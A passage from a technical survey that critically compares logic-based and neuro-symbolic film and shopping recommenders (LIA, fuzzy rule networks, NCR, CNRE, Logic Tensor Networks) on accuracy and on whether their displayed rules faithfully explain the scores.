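LIA beats MultVAE by 1.3%, 1.1% and 3.0% on the three datasets. Pan and colleagues give no standard deviations, repeated runs or significance tests, so we can't easily tell whether these differences are real. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) points out that the choice of random seed alone can meaningfully change a recommender's results, and that variation from such choices sometimes exceeds the claimed improvement. But LIA came first on all three datasets, which makes pure luck less likely. A cautious reader would conclude that it performs about as well as MultVAE, which would already be a good result for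 readable rules.

The choice of competitors is a bigger problem. Pan and colleagues argue that readable models are usually less accurate, and they dismiss nearest-neighbour methods as too limited without testing them. They don't test EASE either. In an independent comparison on MovieLens 1M, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2022), in *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms*, tuned all the methods systematically and measured these values of NDCG@20:

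| Method | NDCG@20 |
|---|---|
| EASE | .335 |
| SLIM | .332 |
| User-based nearest neighbours | .314 |
| MultVAE | .304 |
| Item-based nearest neighbours | .289 |

They prepared the data differently, for example by counting only ratings above 3 as positive, so LIA's .3263 can't be compared directly with the scores in this table. But EASE's lead over MultVAE here is .031, more than eight times LIA's lead of .0036, so EASE may well beat LIA too. EASE's scores are also exact sums. The experiments therefore show that LIA can compete with some opaque recommenders, but they don't show that it is a better choice than EASE for someone who wants readable scores.

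### What the gate and the rules contribute

Removing the gate lowers NDCG@20 by 12.5%, 16.7% and 40.9%, and LIA then scores below even matrix factorisation on every dataset. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model must be able to select an operator separately for each rule to capture people's varied preferences.

The size of the loss is surprising, because the choice of operator doesn't let LIA express anything new. "Ana has watched A and B" is true exactly when "Ana has not watched A or has not watched B" is false. An AND rule that adds 0.87 to a film's score can therefore become an OR rule with reversed atoms that subtracts 0.87, as long as the film's bias rises by 0.87. Making the same change for every film leaves all scores the same, so a model with only OR rules could make every recommendation that LIA makes. The gate probably helps by making good rules easier to find during training.

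Because of this equivalence, one LIA model has more than one exact explanation. One is that *The Green Mile* gets 0.87 because the user has watched all three films. Another is that every user starts with the 0.87 and loses it by missing any of the three, which this user has not done. Rotating the vectors in matrix factorisation had a similar effect, but here both versions of the rule at least make sense to a reader.

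It is also unclear how much of LIA's accuracy comes from its rules, because training also adjusts 7.4 million output weights, one for each pairing of a rule with a film (2,000 rules and the 3,706 films in MovieLens 1M). Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) studied this question for classifiers in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*. When they kept the rules that RRL had learned and refitted only their weights, its average score rose from 67.0 to 71.3 out of 100. With random rules and fitted weights, the score was 66.3, nearly as high as the original RRL's.

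A developer could easily run the same experiment on LIA by fixing 2,000 random rules and training only the output layer. If accuracy barely fell, LIA's explanations would still be exact, but the combinations of films in them would mean little. For example, the AND rule above would not be evidence that *Shawshank*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump* belong together.

Pan and colleagues tried between 500 and 10,000 rules on MovieLens 1M and got the best results with 2,000. They consider this concise enough for people to inspect, but reading 2,000 rules at a minute each would take 33 hours, not counting the output weights. An auditor could realistically check the rules behind one recommendation, or the rules with the largest weights for one film, but not the whole model.

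The model is fast enough to be practical. Each training pass over MovieLens 1M took 0.75 seconds, compared with 0.05 for MultVAE and 2.42 for matrix factorisation. The paper does not give the number of passes, which also affects the total training time. All the methods needed about one second to score the whole test set.

### A fuzzy network with named atoms

A LIA rule can refer to a single film, such as *Forrest Gump*, but not to comedies or highly rated films. *Differentiable Fuzzy Neural Networks for Recommender Systems* (Bartl, Innerebner and Lex, 2025) instead builds rules from atoms that people have defined and named, such as "the film has a high average rating". Fixed calculations give each atom a value between 0 and 1 for a user and a film, and training sets only how much each atom matters in each rule.

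Like HyPER, the network works with partly true atoms, but it defines "and" and "or" differently:

- x and y = x · y
- x or y = x + y − x · y

If two atoms have the values 0.9 and 0.8, "and" gives 0.72 here and 0.7 in HyPER.

Each rule i has a weight w(i, j) between 0 and 1 for every atom j. If a(j) is the value of the atom, the value of the rule is

R(i) = the product over all atoms j of [1 − w(i, j) · (1 − a(j))].

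A true atom contributes a factor of 1, whatever its weight. A false atom contributes a factor of 1 − w, so with a weight of 1 it makes the whole rule false, as in an ordinary AND, and with a weight of 0 it has no effect. The network then combines its rules with OR:

prediction = 1 − the product over all rules i of [1 − R(i)].

Unlike LIA's sum, this is a form of OR, and a rule can never lower the prediction. The network ranks films by the result, a number between 0 and 1.

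The formula for R is the plain product, which Wang and colleagues replaced because it trains badly with hundreds of inputs. The product works well enough in the fuzzy network because that network has far fewer atoms.

### Recovering known rules

Bartl and colleagues first tested the network on artificial data, where they knew the correct rules. They simulated a million ratings and called a film relevant to a user if at least one of these statements was true:

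- The film has a high rating.
- The film is recent and in the user's favourite genre.
- The film is recent and has the user's favourite actor and favourite director.

They also included an irrelevant atom, "the user likes cookies". The network had room for four rules and learned these weights:

| Rule | Recent | Genre | Actor | Director | High rating | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
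| 2 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.993 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.986 | 0.002 | 0.927 | 0.915 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.004 |

Every weight is either above 0.9 or below 0.03, so anyone can read off the three correct rules. Rules 2 and 4 are duplicates, which suggests that developers don't need to know the right number of rules in advance.

The test was easy, however. The data followed the rules without exception, the correct atoms were all available, and a decision tree and the older rule learner JRip also got perfect results. The test shows that the training method works, but gives little evidence of how it would perform on real people's ratings, which follow no such rules.

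### Real film ratings

For MovieLens 1M, the network had 80 atoms, including ones about a film's genre and a user's age, gender and occupation. Bartl and colleagues again allowed four rules and treated ratings of 4 or 5 as relevant. They trained on the oldest 70% of the ratings and tested on the newest 20%. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Method | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (SVD) | .249 | .357 |
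| User and film averages | .246 | .355 |
| Fuzzy rule network | .233 | .343 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | .221 | .331 |
| Nearest neighbours | .218 | .335 |
| JRip | .207 | .324 |
| Decision tree with the same atoms | .196 | .314 |
| LightGCN (a neural network on the user-item graph) | .189 | .306 |

The network beats the other two rule learners, JRip and the decision tree, by a clear and statistically significant margin. It also beats two neural recommenders, though Bartl and colleagues did not tune all the methods thoroughly.

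The comparison with the averages is more revealing, because that baseline ranks films in the same order for everybody. It adds a user's average deviation and a film's average deviation to the overall mean, and the user's part is the same for every film. The fuzzy network ranked films less accurately than this baseline, even though it had atoms about age, occupation and genre.

The ten runs also give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The standard deviation of NDCG@10 for neural collaborative filtering was .002. LIA led MultVAE by .0036 on the same film data, but with a different split and a longer list. That lead could be real, but it isn't large enough to be sure of.

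### The atoms that the printed rule leaves out

Three atoms have much larger weights than the rest: the film has a high average rating, many people have rated it, and the user tends to give high ratings. The other 77 have weights below 0.1. Bartl and colleagues leave atoms with such small weights out when they print a rule, and rule 4 becomes:

*If the film has a high average rating and many people have rated it, then it is relevant.*

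They correctly describe this as a simplification for the reader that doesn't affect the predictions. But the network still uses the atoms hidden from the reader, and many small weights can add up to a large effect.

Suppose both printed atoms are true and 77 others are false. Each false atom multiplies the rule's value by 1 − w, where w is the atom's weight. If all 77 have a weight of 0.02, the value falls to 0.98⁷⁷, or about 21%.

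| Weight of each of the 77 false atoms | Value of the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 46% |
| 0.02 | 21% |
| 0.05 | 2% |

The two printed atoms have weights of 0.636 and 0.279 in this rule. If both were false and all the other atoms were true, the rule would have a value of 0.364 × 0.721, or 26%. So 77 atoms with a weight of 0.02 can lower the rule's value more than the two printed atoms together. A reader of the printed version would expect a popular, highly rated film to satisfy the rule completely, and could not tell why it reached only 21%.

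The true effect depends on the weights, which the paper shows only as a chart, and on how many atoms are false. Some of the 77 will always be true, such as the one for the user's age group. But most atoms of this kind are false for any given person, because each person has only one age group and few films have more than two or three genres. Bartl and colleagues suggest that the small weights still influence the rules and may explain why the large ones are lower than on the artificial data.

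The omitted atoms also affect the ranking. If the two printed atoms are either true or false, they sort all films into four groups, and the top group contains every popular film with a high average. The printed rule cannot order the films within a group. Atoms about the user don't help much, since they have the same values for every film, so the order within the group must come mainly from omitted atoms about the films, such as genre. These are also the atoms that could adapt the list to the user, and Ana would probably find them more interesting than the fact that her recommendation is popular.

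The complete rule with all 80 weights is an explanation by construction, but it is too long to be practical to read. The printed rule is a surrogate for it, and Bartl and colleagues do not measure its fidelity. They leave to future work both tests of different cut-offs and a study of whether users understand the rules. They also warn that training can produce different rules each time, depending on the random starting weights.

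LIA avoids this problem by rounding during training, so an atom that it leaves out of a printed rule has a weight of exactly zero when the model makes a prediction. In the fuzzy network, a weight can approach zero but never reach it, because the function that keeps the weights between 0 and 1 never returns exactly 0 or 1.

### Cutting the rules for news editors

The same research group measured the effect of a cut-off in a later system that predicts which news articles people will click on. In *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks*, Innerebner, Bartl and colleagues (2026) use several layers of AND and OR, and represent negated atoms with negative weights. To print a rule, they delete all connections with weights below a chosen cut-off and treat the remaining weights as 1.

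On data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, the network reached an NDCG@10 of .566, compared with .484 for a decision tree and .465 for an established neural news recommender. On Microsoft's news data, which offered fewer features for the atoms, it scored lower than both. The length of the printed rule depends heavily on the threshold. With the same network, the rule for the Danish data averages 175 logical operators at a threshold of 0.4, 91 at 0.5, and 27 at 0.6. Above 0.8, the printed rule gives the same answer for every article.

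Innerebner and colleagues also check how well the printed rule's ranking agrees with the network's own, and find that the agreement tends to increase with the threshold. They chose 0.55 for their example, which consists of six conditions that an article must meet. Three of them are always true. One, for instance, requires that the article is not 30 to 60 minutes old or is not more than a day old, and no article can be both. Two of the other three are identical. What remains is:

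- The article is no more than a day old, or it belongs to the "page9" category.
- The article is not between 30 and 60 minutes old.

The first condition is plausible, and an editor can infer from it that readers want recent news. The second is strange, and an editor would be right to ask what is wrong with articles in that half-hour. The cut has removed something from the three empty conditions, which are not empty in the network. Their atoms have weights below 1 there, so an article can satisfy the conditions to different degrees, which changes its score.

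One remedy is to let the shortened rules make the recommendations, as the nutrition recommender did with the rules it extracted. For the film network, a developer would set the 77 small weights to zero and measure the accuracy again. Accuracy might drop only slightly, since plain averages did better than the full network. The explanation would then be short and true, but it would also show that the system recommends much the same popular films to everyone.

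## Logical operators applied to learned vectors: Neural Collaborative Reasoning and CNRE

LIA and the fuzzy rule network use rules made of atoms that a person can read and check, such as "the user has watched this film". Neuro-symbolic recommenders, which combine neural networks with logical notation, often use rules that look just as readable, but in some of them each atom stands for a vector of latent factors, and each AND, OR and NOT is a small neural network. Pan and colleagues object that neuro-symbolic recommenders mostly explain outcomes without making the reasoning transparent.

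### A rule made of vectors

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Reasoning*, start from a weakness of recommending similar items. Somebody who has just bought a laptop probably wants a laptop bag, not another laptop. Their system, NCR, therefore asks whether a user's past events imply a new one. If Ana has watched films A and B, the rule for film C is

*If Ana watched A and Ana watched B, then Ana will watch C.*

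In logic, "if X then Y" means the same as "not X, or Y", so NCR can rewrite the rule with only NOT and OR:

*Ana did not watch A, or Ana did not watch B, or Ana will watch C.*

It then computes a score for C as follows:

1. A small neural network combines Ana's vector with film A's vector into a new vector, which stands for the event "Ana watched A". It does the same for B and C.
2. A NOT network turns the vectors for A and B into vectors for "Ana did not watch A" and "Ana did not watch B".
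3. An OR network merges two of the vectors into one, then merges the result with the third.
4. The score is the cosine between the final vector and a fixed vector that stands for "true". This vector consists of random numbers that never change during training.

The films whose rules come closest to "true" rank highest on Ana's list. If she disliked film A, its vector passes through the NOT network one extra time.

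A neural network does not behave like NOT just because somebody gives it that name. Chen and colleagues therefore add penalties to the training objective for breaking logical laws. For example, negating something twice should give back the original, so one penalty is

1 − similarity(NOT(NOT(x)), x),

averaged over all the vectors x. Others cover laws such as "x or false equals x". To teach the networks that order doesn't matter, the program shuffles the events during training. Much of this design comes from *Neural Logic Reasoning* (2020), whose recommender had no user vectors and so did not distinguish between two people with the same history.

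### Equivalent rules with different scores

Penalties only encourage the networks to follow the laws. Chen and colleagues tested how much the form of the rule matters by training NCR on two other versions. One is logically equivalent but also uses an AND network. The other reverses the rule, going from the new item to the past ones. The table shows NDCG@10 on MovieLens film ratings and two Amazon datasets.

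| Rule | MovieLens 100K | Movies and TV | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past events imply the new item (NOT and OR) | .4240 | .4670 | .3878 |
| The same rule (NOT, AND and OR) | .4224 | .4521 | .3626 |
| The new item implies the past events | .4144 | .4506 | .3541 |

The rules in the first two rows are equivalent, so in ordinary logic their scores would be identical. On both Amazon datasets, however, the scores differ by a statistically significant amount. For films and TV, rewriting the rule lowered the score by .0149, nearly as much as the .0164 lost by reversing it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a third network needing more training data, which is plausible. A reader who sees the rule still cannot tell which of its equivalent forms the system computed, even though the form affects the score.

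In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model to push every event vector towards either "true" or "false". Rankings got worse as they strengthened this push, and they conclude that recommendation needs the flexibility of vectors.

There is also a simpler reason for the drop. Ana did watch A and B, so "Ana did not watch A" and "Ana did not watch B" are both false. The whole rule is then true exactly when "Ana will watch C" is true, so her history has no effect on the rule's truth value. That leaves only the network in step 1, which combines Ana's vector with the film's. Her history can influence an NCR score only because the vectors for past events are not exactly "true", or because the networks do not satisfy the laws exactly.

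### What NCR gained in accuracy

In the main test, one item that a user had chosen was mixed with 100 random ones, and each method had to pick it out. The table again shows NDCG@10. GRU4Rec is a neural network that reads a user's history in order.

| Method | MovieLens 100K | Movies and TV | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | .3659 | .4392 | .3472 |
| GRU4Rec | .4122 | .4459 | .3551 |
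| Neural Logic Reasoning | .4151 | .4591 | .3852 |
| NCR without ratings | .4219 | .4550 | .3604 |
| NCR with ratings, no logical penalties | .4219 | .4535 | .3649 |
| NCR with ratings | .4240 | .4670 | .3878 |

The full version of NCR beats GRU4Rec by 2.9%, 4.7% and 9.2%, but GRU4Rec was not given the ratings. Without ratings, NCR leads it by only 1.5–2.4%. The full version leads Neural Logic Reasoning, which did use ratings, by 0.7–2.1%. All these figures are the best of five runs, and the comparison does not include EASE.

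The logical penalties raised NDCG@10 by 3.0% and 6.3% on the Amazon data, but the 0.5% gain on MovieLens was not statistically significant. Penalties that were too strong lowered accuracy.

These tests used only the five most recent items in each history. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interest-Shift-Aware Logical Reasoning for Efficient Long-Sequence Recommendation*, tested NCR on longer histories. When they increased the history length from 50 films to 100 on MovieLens 1M, NCR's NDCG@10 fell from .316 to .207. The score also fell slightly on a set of very long Amazon histories, but rose from .341 to .359 on another dataset. They found that one stretch of a long history can dominate the final vector. The printed rule would not show this, since it joins all 100 films with AND.

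Their own system, ELECTOR, first condenses the history into a few "interest" vectors, then applies the logical networks to them. It was more accurate than all 13 methods in their comparison, including NCR. However, its rules have the form "interest 1 and interest 2 imply this item", so the atoms no longer name items.

### CNRE: from a shopping chain to a path

Online shops record several kinds of behaviour, and people usually view a product before they put it in the cart and buy it. CNRE, the recommender in *Modeling Endogenous Logic*, treats this chain as a rule. "Viewed and in cart and bought" indicates a strong preference, and "viewed" alone indicates a weak one. CNRE needs no product descriptions.

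CNRE first learns vectors for users and items from the network of views, then uses them as the starting point for the vectors for carts, and so on to purchases. It then picks one of three paths based on how far the user got with an item:

| Chain | Path | What CNRE does |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, or the user bought the item without adding it to the cart | Strong preference | Uses the user's and the item's vectors directly |
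| Several steps but no purchase | Medium preference | Computes a confidence score and, if it is below a threshold, finds a similar item and feeds the vectors to an AND network |
| A single step, such as a view | Weak preference | Finds a similar item by a different set of vectors and feeds the vectors to an OR network |

On every path the result is another vector, and a final neural network turns it into a score.

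A person can read the chain and check that it leads to the stated path. The chain explains the choice of path because CNRE actually uses it to make that choice. However, the confidence score and the choice of the similar item both come from vectors. The output includes the similar item but no readable reason for choosing it. A person also can't read what the AND and OR networks do or how the last network computes the score.

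The names of CNRE's AND and OR networks have even less logical meaning than in NCR. The two networks have the same structure and differ only in their learned weights and the vectors they receive. CNRE's training objective rewards good rankings and penalises large weights, but it has no penalties for breaking logical laws, so swapping the networks' names would not change it. The networks also take vectors for a user, an item and a similar item as inputs, rather than statements that could be true or false.

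### CNRE's results

The researchers tested CNRE on data from three Chinese shopping platforms. The data from Beibei, which sells products for mothers and babies, contain 3.3 million interactions by 21,716 users. The Taobao data contain 2.0 million interactions by 48,749 users, and the Tmall data contain 1.4 million by 15,449. The table compares NDCG@10 for CNRE, a version of CNRE without its reasoning step, and three competitors. One competitor, BCIPM, learns from several kinds of behaviour, as CNRE does. The other two, NS-ICF and FENCR, learn rules about attributes, so they could not run on the Beibei data, which have none.

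| Method | Beibei | Taobao | Tmall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-ICF | – | .0339 | .0341 |
| FENCR | – | .0445 | .0452 |
| BCIPM | .0353 | .0768 | .0738 |
| CNRE without the reasoning step | .0469 | .0914 | .0752 |
| CNRE | .0523 | .0976 | .0827 |

CNRE beats BCIPM, the best competitor, by 48%, 27% and 12% on the three datasets. Without the reasoning step, CNRE keeps roughly two thirds of its lead on Beibei and Taobao, so that part of the lead comes from the vectors. On Tmall, it loses most of its lead without the step. On all three datasets, removing the reasoning step lowered accuracy less than using a simpler stage to pass vectors from views to carts to purchases.

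### The evidence that CNRE is explainable

*Modeling Endogenous Logic* claims that CNRE is explainable in its design, its decision process and its results. It argues that the design is explainable because the model's two stages follow front-door adjustment, a method for estimating a causal effect through an intermediate variable. Even if they do, the design is the same for every recommendation, so it can't explain why a particular user got a particular product.

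The researchers counted how often Taobao recommendations took each path in the decision process. Recommendations for users with little activity mostly took the weak path, and those for active users mostly took the medium one. This is nearly true by definition, because less active users leave shorter chains.

The evidence about results consists of two cases from Taobao. In each, the researchers changed one step of the chain and ran CNRE again.

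| Item in the chain | Chain | Network | Recommended item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4350 | Viewed, in cart | AND | 12226 | 0.713 |
| 4350 | Viewed | OR | 956 | 0.652 |
| 22470 | In cart | OR | 21517 | 0.662 |
| 22470 | Viewed, in cart | AND | 7180 | 0.595 |

The path changes as expected each time, but the score does so only for item 4350, where removing the cart step lowers it. For item 22470, adding a view should indicate a stronger preference, but the score drops from 0.662 to 0.595. The paper's explanation is that the newly retrieved vector "may encode negative latent patterns". This explanation relies on latent factors, which the rule was supposed to make readable.

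The scores also belong to different products, so these cases don't show how the change affected the original recommendation. Even a complete account of the chain for item 4350 would not explain why CNRE recommended item 12226. The researchers did not ask any users about the explanations. They considered a large user study infeasible and plan one for later.

### Logic Tensor Networks: rules that shape the training

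Rules can also influence a recommender without taking part in its recommendations. Carraro, Daniele and colleagues, in *Logic Tensor Networks for Top-N Recommendation*, train ordinary matrix factorisation with two rules:

- The predicted rating should be similar to the rating the user gave.
- If a user does not like a genre and a film belongs to it, the prediction should be similar to a negative rating.

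A Logic Tensor Network (LTN) gives each rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the latent factors to make the rules as true as possible. "If x then y" has the value 1 − x + x · y. Similarity is exp(−α · d²), where d is the difference between two ratings and α is a setting.

Suppose Ana doesn't like horror, C is a horror film, and the model predicts 0.6 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). With α = 0.2, one of the values the researchers tried, the genre rule has a truth value of exp(−0.2 × 0.36), or 0.93. Lowering the prediction to 0.2 would raise the truth value to 0.99, so this rule pushes the prediction down. If Ana liked horror, the rule would be true whatever the prediction.

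After training, the rules are no longer needed. The finished model is ordinary matrix factorisation, so a horror film can still come first on Ana's list if its score is high enough.

Carraro and colleagues tested this on 16,351 film ratings by 962 people, who had also rated genres. The table shows how often the model placed a film the user liked in its top ten when that film was mixed with 100 others.

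| Share of film ratings used in training | Matrix factorisation | LTN, first rule only | LTN, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .450 | .464 | .464 |
| 40% | .398 | .409 | .432 |
| 20% | .296 | .376 | .376 |

The largest gain was 27%, with a fifth of the ratings and without the genre rule. Both models learned from the same film ratings in that comparison, so the gain must come from measuring errors differently. The genre rule helped most with 40% of the ratings. It also raised training time on the full data from 51 to 247 seconds, because the program had to check the rule for every combination of user, film and genre.

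Because the rule is readable, people can find mistakes in it. Under the paper's definition, a genre that Ana never rated counts as one she does not like. Users rated about 11 of the 164 genres on average, so the rule may well rank films they would have enjoyed too low. A developer can notice this by reading the definition and correct it before training.

Carraro, in *Neuro-Symbolic Recommender Systems*, criticises systems like NCR for implementing the symbolic part with neural networks, and suggests a way to get explanations from an LTN. After recommending *Avatar*, the service would check whether the film belongs to a genre the user likes, and name that genre as the reason. This explanation is post hoc, because the check uses only a table of users' favourite genres and a table of films' genres, and would give the same answer if the service had picked *Avatar* at random.

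More recently, Eckert, Lesota and Schedl (2026) used LTNs for fairness in *Extending Logic Tensor Networks to Implicit Feedback for Representation-Aware Music Recommendation*. They add rules to matrix factorisation to counter the overrepresentation of music from large markets such as the US, and report smaller disparities with competitive accuracy. The finished model is opaque, but that doesn't matter for this purpose because anyone can measure the share of local music in its recommendations.

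### Recomputing the score by hand

These systems differ from white-box models because a reader cannot work out the score by hand from the displayed rule, even with the facts and any weights printed next to it.

| System | What the reader sees | What the reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| LIA | All active rules, their weights and the bias | The score |
| NCR | "A and B imply C" | Whether the user watched A and B |
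| CNRE | The chain and the path | Whether the path fits the chain |
| LTN | The genre rule | Whether the film belongs to a genre the user does not like |

NCR fails the test even though its rule contains every event used in the calculation. If Ana and Ben have both watched only films A and B, their rules for film C are identical except for their names. Their scores will usually differ because their vectors differ, so the rule alone can't determine the score.

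The amount of arithmetic is a separate problem. If every layer in NCR's networks has 64 numbers, a score based on five past items takes about 176,000 multiplications. A computer can do them in an instant, but the intermediate results, unlike the terms of an EASE score, have no meaning that would help Ana understand the recommendation.

### The case for partial structure

*Neural Collaborative Reasoning* aims mainly to improve recommendations and mentions explainable AI only as a direction for future work. *Modeling Endogenous Logic* makes stronger claims for CNRE. It calls the model's explanations "structurally faithful" because the path is part of the computation, and argues that traceable steps are themselves a core source of explainability. It also argues that choosing the path with another opaque model would destroy this benefit.

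This is a reasonable defence of the path. A developer could record which path each recommendation took, find that most of the bad ones came from the weak path, and change or remove it. Matrix factorisation offers no such starting point. But the defence doesn't apply to the score, which depends on everything that happens after CNRE chooses the path.

The other argument for vectors is that they generalise better than true-or-false atoms. Two films can have similar vectors even if no user has watched both, whereas two separate atoms have no such connection. Zhang and Chen also argue that learned vectors can help make a recommender both accurate and explainable. Zhang is one of NCR's designers.

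The experiments give this argument only limited support. NCR performed worse when its events had to be true or false, but its rule can't use the history in that case. LIA's rules use only true and false, and it performed about as well as MultVAE, which relies on latent factors. CNRE was far more accurate than NS-ICF and FENCR, but FENCR also uses vectors, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vectors. A fairer test would give CNRE and a model with readable atoms the same data on views, carts and purchases. The atoms could be as simple as "the user put this item in the cart but did not buy it".

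## Whether the derivation really is the explanation

A person can recompute a matrix factorisation score from two vectors and still have no idea why the film is on the list, so a calculation that anyone can check isn't automatically an explanation. The argument for explanation by construction needs four premises:

1. The recommendation follows from stated facts and rules.
2. The user sees that derivation.
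3. The atoms in it mean what their names say.
4. A person can follow it.

If all four are true, the user has the actual reason and can understand it. Few of the recommenders covered so far satisfy all four, and the others fail on different ones.

### What it means for a recommendation to follow

Cena, Console and Vernero (2020), in *Logical foundations of knowledge-based recommender systems*, give an exact meaning to the first premise. Their rules run from the item to the user's preference:

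*If a restaurant serves pizza and the meal is dinner, then it suits an interest in Italian food.*

The system starts with a known interest and searches for a restaurant that would account for it. Logicians call this abduction. A mechanic reasons the same way when looking for a fault that would account for a noise, and Cena and colleagues adapted their definitions from earlier work on diagnosing faults.

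An item can fit a preference in a strong or a weak sense. Let K be the rules, the facts about the situation and the recommended item taken together. The designer splits the user's preferences into two groups, P and Q, and the item is a solution if

- K entails P, meaning that every preference in P follows logically from K
- K is consistent with Q, meaning that K does not contradict the preferences in Q.

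Moving a preference from Q to P can remove solutions but never add any. In one example, a user likes pizza and informal places and wants to spend little. In the strong sense, the only solution is restaurant B, which serves pizza. In the weak sense, a fast-food restaurant also qualifies, because no rule excludes it. Strictly, even B would fail if all the preferences were in P, because none of the printed rules connects it with low spending.

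The weak sense can allow bad recommendations. A restaurant with nothing for vegetarians passes if the knowledge base has no information about its menu, just as a programme passes DENOTER's ban on homicide if its description doesn't mention one. Cena and colleagues still prefer the weak sense when rules may be missing, because the strong sense would then reject suitable items. A user who reads "this restaurant fits your preferences" can't tell which sense the system checked.

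Neither sense singles out one item, since ten pizza restaurants would account for the same interest equally well. Cena and colleagues leave the choice among them mostly to separate criteria such as cost or popularity, but they offer one criterion within the logic. A designer can attach an assumption to a doubtful rule, as in "fast food suits people with an informal style, if assumption α holds", and the system can rank solutions that need fewer assumptions higher.

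In most of the logical systems, the rules establish that an item is suitable but not how it ranks. ILASP is an exception because its ordered preferences also determine the ranking. DENOTER ranks by word frequencies, ARES adds ratings and other heuristics, and the nutrition recommender's rules only accept or reject recipes. HyPER, LIA and the fuzzy rule network calculate a number from weighted rules, which is not entailment but is no less exact. The scores do not follow from rules in NCR and CNRE, which compute them with neural networks, or in Logic Tensor Networks, which use their rules only in training.

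### Rudin's case against separate explanations

Much of the appeal of showing the derivation is that it avoids the need for a separate explanation of an opaque model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the opaque model.

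An explanation can predict a model's output well and still rely on features different from the model's. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

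A separate explanation also gives developers two models to debug instead of one. A readable model makes omissions visible. Anyone who reads a user's profile in ARES can see that it covers only ingredients, whereas Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

Rudin writes mainly about high-stakes decisions and debugging. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also separates high-stakes uses from low-stakes ones, such as online advertising. The argument about debugging applies to all recommenders. The argument about high stakes doesn't apply to most of them, since a bad film only wastes Ana's evening, though it might apply to one that picks financial advisers.

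The claim that separate explanations must be wrong somewhere applies to surrogates, which try to imitate a model, but not to deletion, which can give exactly true explanations of an opaque recommender, although short ones are rare. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* introduces SPINRec, which gradually changes another user's history into Ana's and records how much each film affects the score along the way. It repeats this from several other histories and keeps the explanation that scores best on a fidelity measure. The table shows how often the top recommendation stayed in the top five on MovieLens 1M after the researchers deleted the films SPINRec ranked most important.

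| Recommender | Two films deleted | Three films deleted | Four films deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 97.5% | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| Variational autoencoder | 90.3% | 79.1% | 68.7% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 86.4% | 74.7% | 63.7% |

SPINRec matched or outperformed the other methods in the comparison, but three films were usually not enough to push the recommendation out of the top five.

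An exact explanation could fail the same test, so this doesn't prove the explanations false. If 120 small weights make up an EASE score, deleting the three largest may leave the film near the top, even though all three were real terms in the sum. The test therefore measures both whether the explanation names the right films and whether the recommendation depends on only a few.

The fixed-length measures in the table come from *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations* (Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues, 2025). The paper also criticises earlier tests for mixing films that support a recommendation with films that count against it, and for deleting a fixed percentage of each user's history, which gives inconsistent results across users.

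### What each explanation covers

The next table compares the systems on the other three premises.

| System | What the explanation contains | How much of the score it covers | Do the atoms mean what they say? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | Watched films and their weights | All, if the service prints every term | Yes | One term per watched film, about 123 on the Netflix data |
| LIME-RS | Watched films and estimated weights | None exactly, since the weights belong to a surrogate | Yes | A few films |
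| DENOTER | The combined genre and the matching words | All, if the reader accepts the word frequencies | Mostly, but "no homicide" means that the description mentions none | About five lines |
| DEGARI | Matching words | The last step, without the threshold | Yes, though their link to the emotion is often unclear | Often one word |
| HyPER (music version) | Similar artists and listeners, tags, friends, popularity | Unknown, and it omits whatever lowered the score | Mostly | Up to seven kinds of sentence |
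| ARES | An argument tree | One of the two halves of the ranking formula | Yes | A few lines per rule |
| ILASP | Preferences in order of priority | All | Yes, unless the features are principal components | Three to five lines |
| Nutrition rules | The rule that selects the recipe | All of the decision to accept it | Yes | Up to ten ingredients |
| LIA | Active rules and their weights | All | "Watched" does, but "not watched" may reflect missing data | Unreported (the best model has 2,000 rules) |
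| Fuzzy rule network | The atoms with large weights | Unknown, since it omits 77 of 80 atoms | Yes | One line |
| NCR | Past events that imply a new one | None | No, each stands for a vector | Five events |
| CNRE | The chain of behaviour and the path | The choice of path | The chain does, but AND and OR do not | One line |

Rudin's criticism also applies to some of the built-in explanations in this table. A service that shows only the fuzzy network's printed rule, or three titles from an EASE score, gives a summary, even though the complete explanation exists.

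The column about atoms corresponds to what *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A model with anonymous inputs does not meet this requirement, however simple the rest of the model is.

Even when a rule's atoms are clear, an interpretation can go beyond what the rule contains. Pan and colleagues describe one of the LIA rules behind *The Green Mile* as a "thematic cluster of critically acclaimed dramas". LIA only has data on who watched what, not on themes or critics. If a service told Ana that it recommended the film "because you like acclaimed dramas", it would be adding a post-hoc explanation to an exact rule.

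### Why the system has this rule

A derivation shows which rules led to a recommendation, but not why the system has those rules. Cena and colleagues deliberately set this question aside, and their definitions are the same whether an expert wrote the rules or a program learned them. But this question can matter more to the user. Somebody who reads that they like sweet ingredients "except sugar" will want to know where the exception came from.

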